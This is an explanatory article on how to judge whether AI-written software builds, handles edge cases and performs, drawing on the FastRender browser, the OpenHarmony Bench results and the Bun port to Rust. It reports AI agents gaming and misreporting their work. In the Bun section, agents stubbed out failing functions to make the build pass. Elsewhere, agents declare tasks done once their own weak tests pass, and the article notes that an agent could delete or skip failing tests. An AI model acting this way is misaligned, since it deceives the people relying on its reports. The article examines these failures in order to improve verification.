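# How to judge whether AI-generated software builds, handles edge cases and performs adequately

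## What it means for AI-written software to work

Software testing is the practice of finding out whether a program does what its makers and users need. For most of the history of computing, testers could also read the program or ask whoever had written it. That is becoming less common because AI agents now write whole codebases, including all the source files, build scripts and tests. An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, running commands and editing files until it stops or someone stops it. Some of these codebases run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so anyone who wants to use one has to decide whether it works without having read most of it.

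Software can "work" in some senses and not in others. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, describes an example from December 2025. The engineer had written Vendetect, a program that finds code copied from one project to another. A developer who suspected such copying ran Vendetect on two projects, and it crashed. The developer asked the AI model Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function that calls itself repeatedly, which can overflow the memory Python reserves for such calls, and rewrote the function. It then submitted a detailed bug report and a long pull request (a proposed code change that needs approval).

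The engineer had not touched that function for months and found the explanation plausible. The change stopped the crash, but Vendetect now produced no output and its existing tests failed. A few minutes of debugging the original version revealed the real cause. The developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalization, and macOS treats such names as identical by default. Git, the tool that stores a project's history, stopped with an error, which Vendetect displayed in a way that looked like its own crash. The function Claude rewrote was not at fault, because its inputs only ever let it call itself a few times.

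Someone judging the repaired program has three questions to answer:

- Does it build? That is, can a person turn the source code into a running program on a fresh machine by following only the written instructions? Claude's version at least still ran.
- Does it do the right thing on all legitimate inputs? Claude's version did not. The original had a smaller fault here, a confusing error message for one rare kind of project, which the engineer later fixed.
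- Is it fast enough, and sparing enough with memory? The essay gives no timings. A program that produces nothing may well finish quickly, so a stopwatch is of little use until somebody has checked the output.

This is one anecdote, about a model that newer ones have since replaced. But *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a study by the password-manager company 1Password, found the same kind of failure in many AI-written patches. The models were patching complex new security flaws using background information that was partly wrong. On average, only 26% of the patches closed the flaw without weakening security elsewhere or making incorrect changes to the application. The cases were deliberately hard, so this figure should not be taken as the success rate for everyday repairs.

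### The vocabulary of testing, on one line of code

A very small program is enough to introduce most of the terms. Suppose an agent has to write a function that takes a year and answers whether it is a leap year, and writes this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so the function answers yes whenever 4 divides the year exactly.

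A specification states what the software should do, in prose, tests or logic. For a program that identifies leap years, one sentence is enough. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year that is not divisible by 400. So 1900 and 2100 are not leap years, but 2000 is.

A test pairs an input with the expected answer, and a test suite is a collection of tests. If an agent tests its leap-year function on 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the function correctly returns no for the first three and yes for the last. Its pass rate, the share of tests that it passes, is 100%. Its coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests execute, is also 100%, because the function has only one working line and any test will run it. Yet the function is wrong for 1900 and 2100. It counts 100 leap days in every 400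 years, while the calendar has 97, so it is wrong in three years out of 400, and a tester who tries a handful of years at random will most likely miss them. Coverage doesn't reveal the fault either, because the fault is a missing condition and coverage only measures how much of the existing code the tests execute.

Century years are edge cases, meaning unusual but legitimate inputs on which a program that usually works may fail. A careful customer might check 1900, 2000 and 2100 with hidden tests, which the agent writing the software never sees.

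| Year | Correct answer | "Divisible by 4" | "Divisible by 4 but not by 100" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 2022, 2023 | no | no | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | no | **yes (wrong)** | no |
| 2000 | yes | yes | **no (wrong)** |
| 2100 | no | **yes (wrong)** | no |

The last column shows what an agent might write after being told that its function fails for 1900. The new version excludes century years from the leap years but omits the rule that those divisible by 400 are still leap years. It passes 86% of the seven tests, up from 71%, but it now fails for 2000, which the cruder rule got right by luck. This is a regression, meaning something that worked before a change and fails after it. For a hospital or a payroll office, the version with the higher score is arguably worse, since many living people have a record dated 29 February 2000 and very few need dates from 1900 or 2100.

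To mark 1900 as a failure at all, the tester needs an oracle: a source of right answers, such as a standard, a person or a trusted program. The choice of oracle can change the verdict. As Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains, the spreadsheet gets 1900 wrong on purpose. An older program, Lotus 1-2-3, made the same assumption, and Excel copied it so that users could move worksheets from one to the other. Correcting it now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day, whereas leaving it alone spoils only the weekdays before 1 March 1900. An agent whose job is to build a spreadsheet that opens Excel files therefore has to take Excel as its oracle, and for that job "yes" is the right answer for 1900. (Excel handles 2100 correctly, so the one-line function would still fail.)

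The specification also has to settle which inputs are legitimate. The Gregorian calendar dates from 1582, and the Julian calendar before it had a leap year every four years. Under the Naval Observatory's rule, 1500 is not a leap year, but a historian would expect it to be one. Even instructions that seem complete can have gaps like this. The Trail of Bits engineer asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python. All three returned the obvious translation. The two versions agree until the number reaches the largest value the C version can hold. Adding 1 to that value is undefined in C, while Python gives the next number. Choosing the right translation requires knowing what the C programmer expected to happen there.

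Speed needs its own specification. A leap-year function that counted forward from 1600, one year at a time, would give correct answers but waste time on every call. Whether that matters depends on how often other code calls it, so a useful speed requirement includes a number. For example, engineers at OpenAI told their agents that a service should start in under 800 milliseconds.

### Why machine-written codebases are hard to judge

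That requirement comes from *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes a product that OpenAI built in five months with no hand-written code. The codebase reached about a million lines, and the team directing the agents grew from three engineers to seven. Human checking became the bottleneck, and the team handed almost all review to other agents.

Three engineers working for five months would not have had time to read a million lines of code carefully. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, written by the makers of a code-review tool, drew on 2,500 reviews at Cisco and concluded in 2006 that people should read at most about 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than about an hour at a time. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, recommended 200 lines an hour or less, and at that pace code reviews still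 caught only somewhat more than half of the defects. Reading a million lines takes 2,000 hours at 500 lines an hour, and 5,000 hours at 200, which is two and a half years of one person's full-time work. Three engineers have roughly 2,500 working hours between them in five months, so reading everything once at the faster rate would have taken most of their time, and reading it carefully would have taken twice the time they had.

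Review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, which Osmani calls a happy accident in *Agentic Code Review*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when this stopped being true for 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a collapse in quality, but according to the paper this measure is coarse because it leaves out defects that don't lead anyone to reverse a change.

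People who cannot read everything look for signs of care, but these signs have lost much of their value. A tidy repository with a long history, a clear readme (the introductory document) and a full set of tests used to take weeks to produce, and somebody who had put in those weeks had very probably run the program many times. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, the developer Willison (2026) notes that an agent can now produce all of this in half an hour. The result may be as good as the careful project it resembles, but Willison writes, "I can't tell from looking at it," and says the same is true of Willison's own projects.

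An experiment suggests that closer inspection helps less than one would hope. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether a function's result is right, and asked them whether the assertion itself was correct. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about as well as a coin toss, and felt equally sure of themselves in both cases. One faulty assertion, for a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, looked sound and was wrong only when the first list contained a shared number twice.

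Explanations in plain English brought no overall benefit. Poor ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99 on a five-point scale) and less accurate than good ones did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Both are now several generations old, and current models surely make fewer such mistakes. But the experiment tested the programmers, and there is little reason to think the remaining mistakes are easier to see.

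Working programmers seem to have noticed that code that looks right is less likely to be right when AI wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. For an AI-written change, 55.2% said that thinking through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. The experiment with assertions gives some reason to doubt that their own reasoning is enough.

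The remaining difficulty is that the same agent often produces both the code and the evidence that it works. In the OpenAI project, the agents also wrote the tests, the documentation, the review comments and the configuration for continuous integration, the service that automatically builds and tests the code after every change. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe three ways such self-checking can fail, which the leap-year function can illustrate. An agent that only has to satisfy tests for 2021 to 2024 could write a function that answers yes only for 2024. An agent that mistakes the divisible-by-4 rule for the full rule will write a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year, and its function will pass. An agent that knows the full rule may write a correct function but never test a century year, so a later change can break the function without any test failing.

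The second failure occurs in practice. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that tests a model writes after faulty code catch significantly fewer faults than tests generated independently. The third can happen even to a very capable agent. In Sion and April's own experiment, on three small services with precise specifications, the agent's programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, but its own tests missed some of the faults that the experimenters then planted. An agent can therefore write good code without producing good evidence that it works. Its closing message is a poor guide to the quality of either, because agents declare a task done once their own tests pass, even when those tests miss a mistake, as Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

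### Four views of what evidence is enough

One answer is that software works if it passes a test suite that the builder neither wrote nor saw. Sion and April would never accept an agent's own tests as sufficient, and they want the verifier to start from the specification before looking at any code.

Others trust tests that search for failures using enormous numbers of machine-generated inputs. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a decade at a chip company that worked this way without routine code review, and reports that this produced much higher quality than any process that relies on review.

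Any test suite checks only a sample of the possible inputs, and advocates of mathematical proof want a guarantee that covers all of them. The Trail of Bits essay calls for tools that can prove an AI's change preserves the code's intended behaviour.

The last view relies on people reading the code or using the program for a while. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) argues that responsible developers still need some connection to the code. Willison values two weeks of daily use more than the quality of the tests and documentation.

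Many teams combine these, but they disagree, most sharply about whether anyone has to read the code. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a team whose agents work from specifications and scenarios until the results converge, with no human review. Teams also disagree about how much a high pass rate is worth when the remaining failures may fall on the inputs that matter most, as with the year 2000. The tests can themselves be wrong, and then somebody has to check the oracle. A proof can have the same problem, because one could validly prove that the one-line function returns yes exactly when 4 divides the year, even though that is the wrong rule for leap years. People also disagree about whether a second agent, or the same model in a fresh session, is independent enough to check the first. Speed and memory usually have no single right answer, so they have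 to be tested against a limit that someone has chosen or compared with another program.

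## Whether it builds

People who disagree about tests, proofs and code review still agree that software must at least build. This is easy to check and hardly needs an oracle, because a build either produces a program or stops with an error.

A developer's computer is a poor place to check whether software builds, because it usually has years of installed tools, cached files and settings that nobody wrote down. An agent's workspace can fill up in the same way over a long job. A clean build therefore uses a fresh machine and only the written instructions. Some examples below come from FastRender, a web browser that AI agents wrote for the coding-tool company Cursor. In January 2026, programmers argued publicly about whether it built at all.

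1. Start with a fresh machine, usually a virtual machine or container that holds little more than an operating system. Anything the authors installed long ago and forgot to mention will now be missing. For example, the readme that wilsonzlin (the Cursor engineer Wilson Lin) published with *FastRender* tells Mac users to install GNU Make, because one video component needs it and macOS comes with a different version of Make. A developer who already had GNU Make might never notice the requirement. Success on one system is weak evidence about others, so a Mac build and a Linux build are separate checks.
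2. Fetch the source code and its dependencies, meaning other people's code that the program uses. A lock file pins these, which means that it records the exact version of each. Without one, the same instructions may fetch different code next month. This step catches dependencies that have disappeared, but it can't show that the pinned versions are safe or up to date.
3. Follow the written instructions and type nothing else. This catches forgotten commands and undocumented settings. It doesn't catch instructions that leave out an optional part of the program, because everything else will still build.
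4. Compile the code, which translates it into a form the machine can run. The compiler catches syntax errors and calls to functions that no longer exist. In a strict language such as Rust it also catches values of the wrong type and many memory errors. In Python most of these faults appear only when the program runs. No compiler would object to a leap-year function that answers yes for 1900.
5. Link the compiled pieces and libraries into one program. This catches missing libraries, and pieces that rely on functions nobody supplied. Quick checks such as Rust's `cargo check` skip this step, so passing one does not guarantee a working build.
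6. Start the program. This catches missing data files and crashes on launch. A program that opens a window may still do nothing else.
7. Give it one real task, such as loading a simple web page, and look at the result. This catches an empty shell, but it is a single input, so it reveals little about edge cases or speed.

A stricter standard is the reproducible build, in which two people who compile the same source in the same way get files that are identical to the last bit. Timestamps and folder names often prevent this by ending up in the compiled program. When a build is reproducible, anyone can confirm that a program offered for download came from the published source. A faulty program can also pass this check, because compiling it again reproduces the same faults.

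### The argument over FastRender

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 14 January 2026) describes how agents worked for close to a week on "building a web browser from scratch" and wrote over a million lines of code. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, put the project at over 3 million lines, in a statement quoted by nindalf, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News. He called its rendering engine, which turns a page's code into what appears on screen, "from-scratch in Rust", with its own virtual machine for running JavaScript. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Truell's announcement that the browser "kind of works" drew over 6 million views. Cursor's post linked to the code but gave no instructions for building it.

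Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the public code did not compile. Recent CI runs were failing, and the project had accepted pull requests anyway. Looking for a version that worked, embedding-shapes ran `cargo check` on each of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code), and all of them failed.

The code changed quickly after that, so "FastRender builds" was false and then true within one day:

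| Version | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public code, 16 January | embedding-shapes | 34 compile errors |
| Each of the last 100 commits at that point | embedding-shapes | `cargo check` failed every time |
| Newest commit, about five hours after the Hacker News thread opened | A Hacker News user | Built and ran on a Mac, "tragically broken" |
| Code with build instructions, by 19 January | Willison | Built and ran on a Mac, with visible faults |

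The critic, embedding-shape on Hacker News, confirmed there that the newest commit now passed `cargo check`. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, acknowledged "some build errors which have now been resolved". Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post that shares its title with Cursor's, lists all the steps for running the browser: download the repository, fetch one further component, and run a single command that compiles and starts it. The browser displayed Google's homepage mostly correctly, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign beside one of them. The critic's original complaint had proposed that a browser should at least compile and display a trivial page. FastRender failed that test on 16 January and passed it by 19 January.

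Willison later defended Cursor on Hacker News, writing that the project could build the whole time and that people had mistaken failing CI for code that didn't compile. That can't be true of the 100 commits, because embedding-shapes had run the compiler directly. But embedding-shapes also went too far in writing that the browser seemingly "never actually was able to build". Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gives a peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, at which the last 100 would cover six minutes of work. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by the time of the interview in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, which Willison (2026) published a week later. Some earlier version had presumably also run on somebody's machine, since Cursor showed the browser in its announcement.

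Lin's article explains how agents could compile their work constantly and still leave the shared version broken. Each worker agent changed its own copy of the code and merged the result. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could halt all work, because many agents would drop their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. So Cursor let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon after. By Lin's account, the error rate stayed steady, although the code was "perhaps rarely completely clean". Lin suggests keeping a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and repairs it before release.

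This seems a reasonable way to run hundreds of agents, as long as somebody makes the clean snapshot before inviting the public to look. Unfinished software is often in a worse state. Early in the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the compiler reported thousands of errors. In a later FastRender run, a reorganisation left the code heavily broken, and Lin reports that the agents brought it back towards working order within a few days. But nobody can run the full tests on code that doesn't compile, so other faults can accumulate unnoticed. Counting compile errors is a poor substitute for those tests because, as one user pointed out in the Hacker News thread, some errors reveal a fatal flaw in the design while others are syntax mistakes.

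It is less clear who repaired the January version, which matters because Cursor had presented the project as the work of agents running without human help. The critic noticed that the names on the commits kept changing around the time of the repair. Two commits carried the name "Ubuntu", the default for a person logging in to a rented Amazon server, and more than 3,700 carried "root". Another user found that Cursor's agent had contributed to at least one fix. Neither observation settles the question, since anyone can set the name on a commit.

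### Reading a project's CI history

A CI record is convenient evidence because it is dated, often public and quick to read. If the service starts from a fresh machine each time, a long run of passes amounts to a series of clean builds. But each result covers only the particular script the service ran.

Some of FastRender's failures came from errors in the CI configuration file, and Lin said that the failing test was not a standard check. A sister project, an AI-written clone of Excel, succeeded in only 247 of 160,469 runs. According to a user in embedding-shape's thread, the runs were failing because the project had exceeded its spending limit. If so, most of those failures can't be used to judge the code.

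A passing build can also mislead, because an agent with permission to edit the build script can delete the step that fails, and some scripts compile only part of a project. It is worth reading the log to see which commands ran, and checking whether anyone changed the script shortly before the failures stopped.

When the answer matters, it is better to go back through the commits and compile them, as embedding-shapes did. The tester should use the compiler version and components that the instructions specify, or a failure may be the tester's own fault. The result should include each commit's hash, the identifier Git calculates from the commit's contents. In a project that changes hundreds of times an hour, nobody can check a claim that "it builds" without the hash.

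### Checking a claim of "from scratch"

If a program works mainly because of components that people wrote and tested years ago, its success is weak evidence about the code the agents added. The first thing to check is the list of dependencies, which Rust projects keep in `Cargo.toml`. The lock file also lists the dependencies of those dependencies.

Based on FastRender's list, nindalf described the project as Servo "with extra steps". The list included html5ever and cssparser, which read web pages and style sheets for Servo, an open-source browser engine that began at Mozilla. It also included a connection to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine.

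A list of components doesn't show how much a project uses each one, so the next step is to find where the program calls them. The developer of Taffy, a library that calculates page layouts, did this for FastRender's layout code and found that it used Taffy for two modern layout methods, flexbox and grid. The code for older methods looked custom, and similar but not identical to Servo's, although the developer had not compared the two closely. Lin said the agents were also building the systems for combining styles, handling text and painting the page. FastRender's rendering mistakes were so obvious that Willison doubted it was a wrapper around an existing engine.

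Settling the argument about JavaScript required running FastRender as well as reading its code. Lin maintained that the browser had its own JavaScript engine, while another reader found both that engine and QuickJS in the source, with logic for choosing between them. So nindalf proposed loading Acid3, a public test page that relies on JavaScript. Another user loaded it in the official build and posted a screenshot, and nindalf concluded from it that no JavaScript was running. In Willison's interview, Lin explained that the agents had switched JavaScript off because their engine was unfinished, and that one of them had added QuickJS as a stopgap.

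Borrowed code can also sit inside the project. FastRender's agents had copied Taffy into the repository and modified it, so a check should include folders with names like `vendor` or `third_party`, and a count of newly written lines should exclude them. Software may also run another program to do part of its work, and a dependency list may not mention that program. One AI-written C compiler relied on the assembler and linker of GCC, an existing compiler. A reviewer can search the source for commands that start other programs (`Command::new` in Rust, `subprocess` in Python), or run the software on a machine that lacks the suspected program.

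A copy detector such as Vendetect may find copied code, but imitation is harder to detect because a borrowed design can leave no matching passages. The consultancy Software Improvement Group quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who found that the agents used Servo and Google's Chromium as guides in their planning documents.

How much outside code a project built "from scratch" can use depends partly on how the term is defined. Lin, again posting as wilsonzlin, suggested that a dependency is acceptable if other major browsers use it too, which would permit the graphics library Skia. One reply called "from scratch" "inarguably wrong" because FastRender used so much outside code. Lin later accepted that the agents had borrowed some parts they could have written, blamed an oversight in the instructions, and reported that a list of forbidden libraries fixed the problem in a later run.

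The critic then built a browser to a stricter definition. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, describes the result: 20,000 lines of Rust, written by a single agent under the developer's direction in three days, with no outside Rust packages. It still used the operating system's own software for images and text. Willison's blog appeared in it almost correctly, with one image missing. (Willison ran a ready-made download, so this was a test of the program and not of whether its source builds.)

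FastRender had about 1.6 million lines by Willison's count, 80 times as many. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, who found it impressive that the browser worked at all but said that Servo and its rival Ladybird do much more with fewer lines, about a million each.

### What a successful build is worth

After FastRender built, it still drew pages wrongly and ran no JavaScript. *OpenHarmony Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, August 2026), by researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities, measured how often agents deliver software that builds but doesn't do what it should. OpenHarmony is an operating system for phones and other devices. In each of the benchmark's 153 tasks, an agent must change an existing app: 32 tasks add a feature, 50 implement a detailed specification and 71 fix a bug.

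The agent never sees the tests. When it finishes, the benchmark builds the app. If the build fails, the agent gets up to five attempts to repair it, guided only by the build output. The benchmark then installs the finished app on a simulated phone and operates it as a user would. A task counts as complete only if the app builds and passes every check. The researchers tested eight models in the same agent software, running the full set of tasks three times with each model.

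Between 59% and 88% of first builds succeeded, depending on the model. After repairs the figure was 94.8% to 100%, yet the agents completed only 48.4% to 58.4% of the tasks. Four of the models show how loosely the measures are connected:

| Model | First build succeeded | Final build succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 67.1% | 98.0% | 58.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 87.6% | 98.9% | 57.3% |
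| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 100% | 52.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 59.3% | 94.8% | 48.4% |

An app that fails to build has failed the task, because nobody can use it, but a successful build adds very little evidence that the task was completed. MiniMax-M3 completed 48.4% of all its tasks and 51% of those where the app built, so learning that the build had succeeded would raise one's estimate of the chance of completion by less than three percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's apps always built, so learning this would not change the estimate at all.

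One reason is that every task begins with an app that already builds. An agent that changed nothing would score 100% on builds and 0% on tasks, so the final build rate mostly measures whether the agent left the app broken. Another is that when the repair loop gives the agent only compiler errors, the agent can remove them by fixing the feature or by deleting it, and the build succeeds either way.

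Of the eight models tested on the 50 specification tasks, Kimi-K3 had the lowest final build rate (96.7%) but completed the most tasks (34.7%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro built every app but completed the fewest tasks (24%).

The eight models did not include Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's, which might well complete more of the tasks. The all-or-nothing scoring also widens the gap, because a specification contains nearly three checks on average. In one specification, a chat app has to open a tray of options, enlarge the text box for a long message, send the message, and bring back the plus icon when the user deletes the text. An app that builds and does everything except bring back the plus icon counts as a failure, as does one that builds and does none of these things.

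## The case for an independent test suite

Getting better evidence than a successful build requires running the program and checking its answers. Advocates of independent testing argue that this can replace reading the code. They say passing a large test suite is better evidence than reading a million lines, provided the suite existed before the AI wrote any code and its tests depend only on what the program does.

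Reading that much code carefully would take one person years, and the review would start to go out of date with the next change, whereas a computer can rerun a test suite after every change. The agent's misunderstandings also can't have influenced a suite written before it started work. If the agent forgets that 1900 wasn't a leap year, a test for 1900 that somebody wrote ten years earlier will still fail. Developers often add a test when they fix a bug, so the suite of a mature program records many past failures, and someone reading new code has no such record of what to look for.

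### What makes a suite independent

If someone or something other than the agent writes the tests, that author will make mistakes too, but there is less reason to expect the same mistakes the agent made.

When the tests were written also matters, because tests written before the code can't contain mistakes copied from it. A quick way to produce tests afterwards is to run the finished program and record its output as the expected answers. Such tests can detect later changes, but the program will pass them at first however wrong its output is.

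Tests that only give a program an input and examine its output can be reused unchanged when the program is rewritten in another language. If the tests call the program's internal functions directly, whoever rewrites the program has to translate them too, and can introduce the same misunderstanding into both.

An agent with permission to edit the tests could pass by deleting a failing test, marking it to be skipped, or loosening its checks. A team can prevent this by keeping a master copy of the tests where the agent can't edit it and using that copy for the final run. An outside reviewer can use Git to list every change to the test files since the agent started work.

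A suite can meet all these conditions and still be visible to the agent. An agent that can read a test for the year 1900 could add an exception for that year alone and leave 2100 wrong. This becomes less practical as the number of checks grows, but a score on visible tests still measures how well the agent did on tests it was trying to pass.

### Conformance suites

A conformance suite is a set of tests that anyone can run on a program to check whether it follows a public standard. Test262, for example, is the official suite for JavaScript's standard, ECMA-262. Such a suite is about as independent as tests can be, because people can write it from the standard without knowing how any particular program is built. For the same reason, it covers only what the standard requires. Excel would fail a suite based on the calendar rules because it treats 1900 as a leap year, even though its users need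 it to do so.

Sometimes an older program serves as the standard. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, as the more established Node.js does. Bun's developers want it to run anything written for Node, so they test it with a copy of Node's own tests. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that the August release passes 1,517 more of these tests than its predecessor. It passes 403 of 415 tests for `http`, which handles web traffic, and 349 of 358 for reading and writing files, but only 28 of 81 for Node's built-in test runner and 22 of 110 for the debugging interface. Separate results like these are more useful than one overall score because users can check the parts they depend on, such as `http` for someone who runs a web server.

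### How agents ported Bun

In May 2026, agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The fullest account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and much of the port relied on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The account is therefore a company's description of what its own product can do, though it gives unusually many details that outsiders can check in the public code.

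The old version of Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers have to specify when each piece of memory is released, and Bun's developers kept finding memory leaks and crashes caused by using memory that had already been released. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that porting the code by hand would take three engineers about a year, working on little else. With agents, the port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

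Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the old structure and behaviour, so that the old tests would still apply. Bun's developers had written those tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that Bun itself runs, so the same files could check both the old Bun and the Rust translation. For this reason Willison, in a short commentary also called *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), says that the tests could act as a conformance suite. The standard they checked against was the old Bun, including any faults that its tests accepted.

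| Dates in May | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Write a translation guide, try it on three files, then translate all 1,448 | A complete translation that didn't work |
| 6 | Fix about 16,000 compile errors | The code compiled |
| 6–8 | Start the program and run the tests on the agents' own machine | Bun could run its tests |
| 8–14 | Run the tests in CI on six combinations of operating system and processor | Failing test files fell from 972 to none |
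| 14 | Merge the port into the main codebase | 1,009,257 added lines |

*How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, an outside analysis by michaellady (2026), also gives the final count as 2,188 files.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the proposed change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One change called a library to close a connection, then released the memory involved before the library had finished with it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the program would release the same memory twice.

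The reviewers also helped stop the agents from cheating to get a successful build. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem was gone.

In the first CI run, nearly a quarter of the test files failed. Two days later, 23 files were still failing. The full suite first passed on Linux, and almost a day later, on 11 May, it passed on Windows. Both platforms then alternated between passing and failing as the agents kept changing the code, until one version passed on all six platforms on 14 May. That version passed 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 separate checks on Linux, and 57,337 tests containing about a million checks on Windows.

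*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) reports a 99.8% pass rate at the merge, while Sumner reports 100% on every platform. The lower figure probably dates from a few days earlier, when the port was nearly finished. The difference matters because 0.2% of the Linux suite is about 120 tests.

Sumner checked that the tests were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, but tests could still have been edited. One old test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Either the test or the program then had to change, and Sumner doesn't say which. Changing the test would have been reasonable here, but an outsider should review each edit like this, because an agent could describe a harmful one in the same way.

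After every test passed, Sumner was confident enough to merge the new code but not yet to release it. The team then completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and fixed the problems it found. They also began continuously fuzzing every part of Bun that interprets code or data files, which means running those parts on huge numbers of generated inputs. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

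### The regressions that the tests missed

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four of them in detail. The last column below is an inference from those explanations.

| What went wrong | How the port caused it | Why the tests probably missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Some web projects stopped updating properly while their developers edited them | A necessary step sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds | Debug builds worked, and the fault needed a particular kind of project |
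| Bun crashed on certain text with an odd number of bytes | The Zig code ignored the extra byte, but the Rust code treated it as a fatal error | No test used that input |
| Bun crashed on some very large projects | An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used up to 2,048 | The test projects were too small |
| An update screen showed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr" | Rust processed colour codes after inserting the name, and Zig did so before | No test checked exactly what that screen displayed |

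These faults need different remedies. A new test case is enough for the odd byte or the misspelled name. The developers could have caught the missing step by testing that kind of project on the exact build they planned to release. For the large projects, the temporary value had cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. A test would have needed to create more than a quarter of a million names to find this, and few developers would think to write one unless they had reason to suspect a limit.

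Reading the code would not obviously have worked better. According to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The agents reviewed every line, and Sumner read a lot of the Zig and Rust side by side, but these faults remained. The limit on file names is an exception, because the agent had left a comment calling the value a "stand-in" until a later phase. A search for that word, or for "placeholder" and "temporary", would have taken seconds. Anyone who relies on a test suite should still run this kind of search.

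Nineteen regressions is few for a port of more than half a million lines, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. But these are only the ones that people and tools had found by early July, before the first stable release, so the true number is certainly higher.

### The critics and the releases

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), asks why anyone should trust these tests when they had failed to catch so many bugs in the Zig version. Kelley has a stake in the argument too, since Bun left Zig and its monthly donations to the Zig foundation had stopped, although Kelley says the foundation was relieved to see Bun go.

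The objection is strong against any claim that the new Bun is free of bugs, because tests that missed leaks and crashes in one language can miss them in another. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the port behaves like the original, because a translation could be faithful and still carry over a bug that the tests missed. The team also relied on Rust's compiler, as well as the tests, to catch memory faults.

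That protection has gaps, because Rust lets programmers mark a passage as `unsafe`, which permits operations whose safety the compiler can't check. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* cites a count of 13,365 such blocks, and Sumner's own figure is similar. Sumner adds that they contain about 4% of the Rust code, that most are a single line, and that Bun will always need some because it uses large libraries written in C and C++. The compiler now checks the other 96% in ways that Zig's compiler never did, so Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* goes too far in suggesting, based on the number of blocks, that the port failed to deliver the memory safety that was supposed to justify it. But a mistake in one unsafe line can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so the unsafe code deserves much more attention than its share of the lines suggests.

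Kelley also describes the port as a million lines of unreviewed code. In the account published a day earlier, Sumner writes that agents reviewed all of it and that Sumner checked their work and read many passages, though no person read everything. The two also contradict each other on fuzzing. Sumner writes that the team was already fuzzing the Zig version around the clock. Kelley calls this a fabrication and says Bun's developers had told the Zig team they weren't fuzzing anything. Readers can judge the later fuzzing of the Rust version without settling this dispute, because it is a separate claim.

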